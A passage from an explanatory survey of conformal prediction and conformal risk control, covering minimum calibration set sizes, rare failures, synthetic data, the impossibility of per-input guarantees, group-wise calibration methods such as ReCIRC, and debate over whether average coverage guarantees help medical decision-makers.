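Two of the 2026 extensions are missing from the table because they have no fixed error limit. The stability correction depends on an estimate of β, and conformal policy control depends on how far the new policy departs from the safe one. The limit of 99 assumes a calibration set of fixed size. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) addresses the case where the set keeps growing and the developer wants a guarantee at every size.

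*Risk Control*, a documentation page for the open-source library MAPIE, compares risk-controlling prediction sets, Learn-then-Test and conformal risk control by their guarantees, their assumptions about the data and whether they allow non-monotone losses. A fourth method, automatically adaptive conformal risk control (AA-CRC), learns a different threshold for each input.

For models that list several labels, the library offers Learn-then-Test for precision, which is the share of listed labels that are correct. It offers the other three methods for recall, which is the share of correct labels that the model lists. Only recall is monotone.

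MAPIE's documentation calls δ the "confidence level", although its formula guarantees the risk with probability 1−δ. It also equates α with one minus the confidence level. A user who followed the first description and set δ to 95% would get a guarantee that may hold for only 5% of calibration sets. The documentation also warns that no valid setting may exist for a given model, dataset, risk target and confidence level.

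### The smallest usable calibration set

How few examples can a developer get away with? The best possible result is no errors at all. The exact binomial test then passes if (1−α)^n is at most δ, which means

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1−α)

For small tolerances this is about ln(1/δ)/α. For conformal risk control, the term B/(n+1) alone must not exceed α, so the developer needs

n ≥ B/α − 1

The table gives the smallest calibration sets when B is 1.

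| Tolerance | 95% confidence | 99.9% confidence | 99.9999% confidence | Conformal risk control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 66 | 132 | 9 |
| 5% | 59 | 135 | 270 | 19 |
| 1% | 299 | 688 | 1,375 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 6,905 | 13,809 | 999 |

Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9999% divides the failure probability δ by 50,000 but takes less than five times as many examples, because the number required grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. Dividing the tolerance α by 100 takes about 100 times as many.

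Using the small numbers of examples in the last column does not ensure that the true error rate stays within the tolerance for a particular calibration set. With 99 calibration examples and a tolerance of 1%, conformal risk control allows no errors on those examples, yet the true error rate exceeds 1% for 37% of calibration sets.

The minimum number of examples rises if the model makes any errors on them. At a tolerance of 1% and 95% confidence, one error raises it from 299 to 473. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) tabulates upper bounds on the error rate at 90% confidence. With 100 examples, the bound is 2.3% after no errors, 3.8% after one, 9.1% after five and 15% after ten.

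Because errors come in whole numbers, adding examples can break a guarantee. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) considers a developer who runs split conformal prediction at a level of about 5% and wants the true error rate to stay below 10% with 95% confidence. By the binomial formula, 29 to 38 examples are enough. At 39 the method allows one error, and the guarantee fails until there are 46 examples. It fails again at 59 and 60, then always holds from 61 on.

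Otherwise, too few examples usually make these procedures more cautious, not invalid, as Bedi and colleagues found with CARE.

### Rare and severe failures

A low tolerance requires many examples, which matters most for failures that are rare and severe. To show with 95% confidence that a system recommends a fatal drug dose in at most one case in a million, a developer needs about 3 million labelled examples with no such failure. Conformal risk control needs 999,999 examples.

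With 1,000 examples and no failures, the developer can certify with 95% confidence a failure rate of at most 0.3%, however safe the system is. No procedure can certify a lower rate at that confidence without further assumptions, because a system that fails in 0.3% of cases would still pass all 1,000 tests about 5% of the time.

The same limits apply to small groups within the data. *When accuracy hides risk* (2026) studies software that monitors gallbladder surgery and confirms when the surgeon has a clear enough view of the anatomy to cut safely. It requires a separate guarantee for cases where experts disagreed about the view. At 90% confidence, this takes at least 22 disputed cases for a tolerance of 10%, 45 for 5% and 230 for 1%. One collection had 20 disputed cases, too few for any of the three. Another had 135, enough for 10% and 5% but not for 1%. If any group that needs a guarantee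 is too small, the software never confirms anything.

*A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) describes a similar shortage in a system that decides which cases a person must review. At a tolerance of 10%, setting the threshold for true events requires at least nine labelled events. A calibration set of 31 cases contained about seven on average. With 40 cases, the expected number was above nine, but about 40% of random splits still had too few. Calibration and checking the result also drew on the same few events, so a larger calibration set left fewer for the check.

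### Adding synthetic data

If real labels are scarce, a developer may have plenty of synthetic examples, such as images from a generative model. Treating them as real would break the guarantee if they differ from real data in some important way. *General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (Bashari, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes them usable by accepting a slightly higher error limit, α + ε. (Here ε is the extra tolerance, not the error tolerance of PAC learning.) The method calibrates three times:

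1. on the real data alone, at level α;
2. on the real data alone, at the looser level α + ε;
3. on the real and synthetic data together, at level α.

An answer is in the final prediction set if it is in the set from step 1 and in at least one of the sets from steps 2 and 3. If the sets are nested, the final set is no larger than the cautious set and no smaller than the loose set, both of which use only real data. The average error is therefore at most α + ε even if the synthetic data are worthless.

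Suppose the developer has 30 real examples, with α and ε both at 5%. On its own, conformal risk control allows no errors among those examples for a 5% target and two for a 10% target. The synthetic data can only move the threshold between the ones set for these two targets. If the synthetic data resemble the real data, the average error rate can stay close to 5% while the lists of answers get shorter.

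Bashari and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a protein whose structure the program AlphaFold had predicted. The task was to decide which parts of the prediction to trust. With real data alone and an error limit of 5%, the system rejected the whole structure. With synthetic data and a limit of 10%, it rejected 86%, a small gain given that the error limit had doubled.

### What no procedure can promise for a single input

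Every guarantee so far averages over inputs. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells each patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The stated range could be right for 95% of patients overall and still be wrong for every patient under 25. In Vovk's example, an overall error rate of 5% was 10% for men and 0% for women.

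A patient would like a guarantee for people exactly like them:

P(the set misses the right answer | input = x) ≤ α, for almost every x

No useful procedure can guarantee this for every distribution if inputs vary continuously. Vovk proves this impossibility by changing a part of the population that the calibration set almost never includes.

Suppose a procedure keeps the promise at 10%, yet for some range of inputs it omits the answer "healthy" in more than 10% of calibration draws. We can shrink that range until it contains only one patient in a million. Now imagine a second population, identical to the first except that everyone in this range is healthy. A calibration set of 1,000 patients has a 99.9% chance of including nobody from the range, so it almost always looks the same in both populations. The procedure therefore omits "healthy" about as often as before. In the second population,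 though, "healthy" is always the right answer for these patients, so their error rate is above 10% and the promise fails. (Shrinking the range further removes the remaining 0.1% discrepancy.)

The procedure must therefore include "healthy" at least 90% of the time, and the same argument applies to every other answer. If the answers are numbers, the prediction set must have infinite length at least 90% of the time.

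The argument does not apply to an input that occurs with positive probability. If patients differ only in ten yes-or-no features, a developer with enough data can calibrate separately for each combination.

Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee would be easier to achieve, one that holds for every group making up at least a share s of the population rather than for every input. A simple way to achieve it is to lower the overall error rate to α × s. Even if all the errors fall in one group of size s, the error rate within that group is then at most α. To guarantee 95% coverage in every group containing at least 10% of patients, the doctor would need 99.5% coverage overall.

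The main theorem shows that, when inputs vary continuously, the expected length of any method's prediction sets must be about as large as with the simple method, apart from some savings from returning an empty set at random.

The reason is again a limit of the data, which can't rule out that each input has one fixed answer. With continuous inputs, no two examples share the same input, so nobody can tell from the data whether answers vary at random among identical inputs. If each input does have one fixed answer, the examples that a procedure gets wrong are themselves a group defined by inputs, and the promise has to cover groups that contain all of them. If such a group makes up 10% of the population and has an error rate of at most 5%, the overall error rate is at most 0.5%.

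In the running example, a 10% tolerance for every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population requires an overall tolerance of 1%. Conformal risk control then allows nine errors in 1,000 instead of 99, and a test at 95% confidence allows four instead of 84.

### Guarantees for chosen groups

The theorem is restrictive because it covers every conceivable group, including ones nobody could describe. A developer who names the groups in advance can do much better by calibrating each one separately. Vovk recommends at least about 100 calibration examples for a typical group.

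Suppose the 1,000 examples come from ten hospitals with 100 patients each. Conformal risk control then allows nine errors per hospital, or 90 in total, only nine fewer than it allows for a single guarantee over all 1,000 examples. Requiring 95% confidence at each hospital lowers the limit to four errors per hospital, and requiring 95% confidence that all ten hospitals are within the tolerance lowers it to two.

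Barber and colleagues also give a method for overlapping groups, such as "patients similar to this one". For each input, the method finds every sufficiently large group that contains that input and uses the most cautious of their thresholds. The required width of the intervals depends on the VC dimension of the collection of groups. If the collection is rich, finding the most cautious threshold may also take too much computation.

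Small groups remain a problem. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) audits predictions of how Alzheimer's disease progresses. The prediction sets covered the easily predicted majority too often and high-risk patients too rarely, and these errors offset each other, so overall coverage was on target. Separate repairs for rare groups and for groups with extreme outcomes restored the intended coverage for most high-risk patients, but not for the rarest groups, which had fewer than 20 calibration examples, such as people with two copies of a gene variant linked to the disease.

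### Adapting the setting to each input

*ReCIRC* (Resende, Graziadei and colleagues, 2026), published in September 2026, needs no list of groups. It starts from the observation that one threshold means different things for different inputs. On an easy image, a threshold of 0.6 may miss 10% of a polyp's pixels, while a hard image may need a threshold of 0.2 for the same result. The method therefore calibrates a risk budget, a, in place of the threshold:

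1. Use separate labelled data to train a second model that predicts the average loss for any input at any setting.
2. For a budget a, give each input the least cautious setting with a predicted loss of at most a.
3. Apply the ordinary rule of conformal risk control to a, and keep the largest budget that passes.

If the second model underestimates the loss, step 3 corrects for it on average. Suppose the actual average loss is 13% at a budget of 10%. Calibration then picks a smaller budget, perhaps 7%. The overall guarantee holds however bad the second model is, and requires the same minimum of B/α − 1 examples.

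The loss for a particular input is harder to guarantee. Resende and colleagues prove that this loss is at most the budget plus the largest amount by which the second model underestimates that input's risk. Nobody knows this amount in practice, so the result doesn't contradict Vovk's. A developer can check for problems by comparing the actual loss with the budget in chosen groups, such as easy and hard images.

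They compared the method with ordinary conformal risk control and AA-CRC in eight settings, three of them simulated, with 20 repetitions and a tolerance of 10%. They divided the test inputs into groups, mostly by difficulty, and recorded the average loss in the group where it was highest.

| Task | Ordinary conformal risk control | ReCIRC |
|---|---|---|
| Outlining gut polyps | 39.4% | 10.9% |
| Recognising letters | 28.6% | 18.5% |
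| Medical insurance costs | 20.2% | 12.8% |
| Labelling news articles | 17.2% | 11.4% |

ReCIRC had the lowest worst-group loss in all eight settings, although its lead over AA-CRC was sometimes small enough to be due to chance. AA-CRC reached 14.1% on the news articles and 20.6% on insurance costs, where it did no better than the ordinary method. In letter recognition, the worst group's loss stayed well above the tolerance even after the correction. ReCIRC's predictions were larger in some tasks and smaller in others.

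### How many inputs can have a high error rate?

A developer who can't control the error rate for each input can still limit how many inputs have a bad one. Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, does this with Markov's inequality. If the average error rate over inputs is at most α, then for any share s,

at most a share s of inputs have an error rate above α/s

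With a tolerance of 10%, at most 20% of patients can have an error rate above 50%. This bound holds for any valid prediction set and any distribution, and Vovk's example shows that it can't be improved in general. In that example, the average error rate is 5%, and the men, who make up half the population, have an error rate of 10%.

Colombo explains that this is compatible with the impossibility result because the bound becomes uninformative when it has to cover nearly all inputs. At a tolerance of 10%, the error rate could still be 100% for a tenth of patients, and the bound doesn't identify which patients those are.

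For conformal risk control, the error rates in this bound are also averages over calibration sets. If a developer allows 84 errors instead of 99, the same inequality applies to the deployed threshold, so with 95% confidence, at most 20% of patients have an error rate above 50%.

Colombo gives another bound, based on Cantelli's inequality, that uses the variance V of the error rate across inputs. At most a share s of inputs have an error rate above

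α + √(V × (1−s)/s)

Without any information about V, one has to assume its largest possible value, α(1−α), and the second bound is then never better than the simpler one. For s above α the simpler bound is tighter, and for s below α both allow an error rate of 100%. The second bound helps only if V is small. In Colombo's tests on four datasets with a tolerance of 5%, the estimates of V were between 0.007 and 0.015. With the same tolerance and a V of 0.01, the second bound guarantees that at most a tenth of inputs have an error rate above 35%, compared with 50% from the simpler bound.

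But the variance is an estimate, and the theorem requires a limit on the estimation error. Colombo notes that no such limit is available for finite samples without further assumptions, and sets the error to zero in the experiments. The variance may be more useful for comparing methods than for certifying one. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) offers other measures for comparing methods, and open-source software to compute them.

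*Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) points out that the quality of a prediction for one person often depends more on the model's estimate than on the conformal step. A model that can identify which patients are hard to predict can give them larger prediction sets, which brings their error rate closer to everyone else's.

### Is an average guarantee useful for decisions?

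The computer scientist Ben Recht has argued that average guarantees are often of little use to decision-makers. Jessica Hullman's *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?* (2024) summarises his argument and replies to it. A doctor wants to know about the patient in the room, and coverage averaged over all patients doesn't provide that. Acting on predictions can also change who arrives next, which breaks exchangeability. If the doctor can correct a bad choice later, Recht thinks a single best guess followed by corrections is enough for nearly optimal decisions. He also objects that researchers are preoccupied with guarantees that don't limit the width of the intervals. A method can guarantee 95% coverage from two data points, but only with intervals too wide to use.

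*A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) questions whether a guarantee that averages over calibration sets is clinically relevant, since a hospital has only one. It recommends the high-probability version but warns that this can also be meaningless in practice.

The error rate can also be higher among the predictions people act on than among all predictions. Suppose a classifier with a 10% error rate returns a single diagnosis for 700 of 1,000 patients and longer lists for the rest. A doctor might trust the single diagnoses most, but all 100 errors could be among them, which would make their error rate about 14%. The silenced hospital alarms in Park and colleagues' experiment had this problem.

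Coverage also doesn't account for how harmful each mistake is. Suppose a patient's prediction set contains "cold" and "flu". Sending the patient home has a loss of 1 if either is right, but a loss of 1,000 if the patient has a dangerous illness outside the set. Keeping the patient for observation has a loss of 20 in every case. If the doctor knows only that such sets miss the truth 10% of the time, the expected loss from sending patients home could be as high as 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 100.9. Observation is then the safer choice because of the possible loss from an illness outside the set. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) derives the best policy for this worst case. The policy weighs the largest loss inside the set against a penalty for losses outside it.

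These objections are strongest when a person must make one high-stakes decision about one individual. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls the relationship between coverage guarantees and a decision-maker's goals "murky". *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (Zheng and Jin, 2026) adds that the outcome may depend on the action. A doctor can't tell from a set of likely outcomes under one treatment what would happen under another.

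The strongest theoretical reply is *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025). It considers a risk-averse decision-maker who wants a limit on the loss that holds for, say, 90% of decisions. For this decision-maker, a prediction set with average coverage is the right summary of the uncertainty, and the best rule is to choose the action with the smallest worst-case loss inside a well-designed set. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) explains that whenever the set contains the truth, the loss can't exceed the worst case inside the set, so the limit holds at least as often as the set contains the truth. The lecture notes also show that, with the best choice of set, a risk-averse decision-maker loses nothing by seeing only the set.

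In the example, this rule sends the patient home because the largest loss inside the set is 1. That limit holds for at least 90% of such decisions, but the rule doesn't limit the loss in the rest. Kiyani and colleagues and the critics are partly answering different questions. Average coverage suits someone who wants a limit that holds in most cases, but keeping the expected loss low also requires considering outcomes outside the set.

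A decision-maker can also ask for a low average loss over the worst 10% of outcomes, which would favour observation here. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Control* (2026) finds that this objective leads to a similar prediction set.

Hullman replies that no method captures all the uncertainty, so the value of a prediction set depends on what the doctor would use instead. A longer list indicates that the prediction is uncertain, and it may remind a hurried doctor of a condition they had overlooked. A reader of the post pointed out that many medical decisions leave little room for correction. Hullman writes in *conformal prediction and people* (2024) that an incomplete measure of uncertainty is often better than a single estimate.

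Hullman also thinks that some sceptics underestimate the methods. *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* (2024) includes in its list of misconceptions the belief that conformal prediction can give only a guarantee averaged over calibration sets and patients. In the same post, Hullman criticises enthusiasts who describe extensions to changed data as if these extensions needed no further assumptions.

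There is some evidence that people benefit from prediction sets. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) reports a preregistered randomised trial in which people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets that had the same coverage guarantee. Since the guarantee was the same, the benefit must come from the varying size of the conformal sets. Earlier tests were less convincing because the experimenters had picked the images by hand, which invalidated the guarantee. We can't tell from the trial whether doctors would decide any worse with a list of the model's top answers and no guarantee, which is the question Hullman raises.
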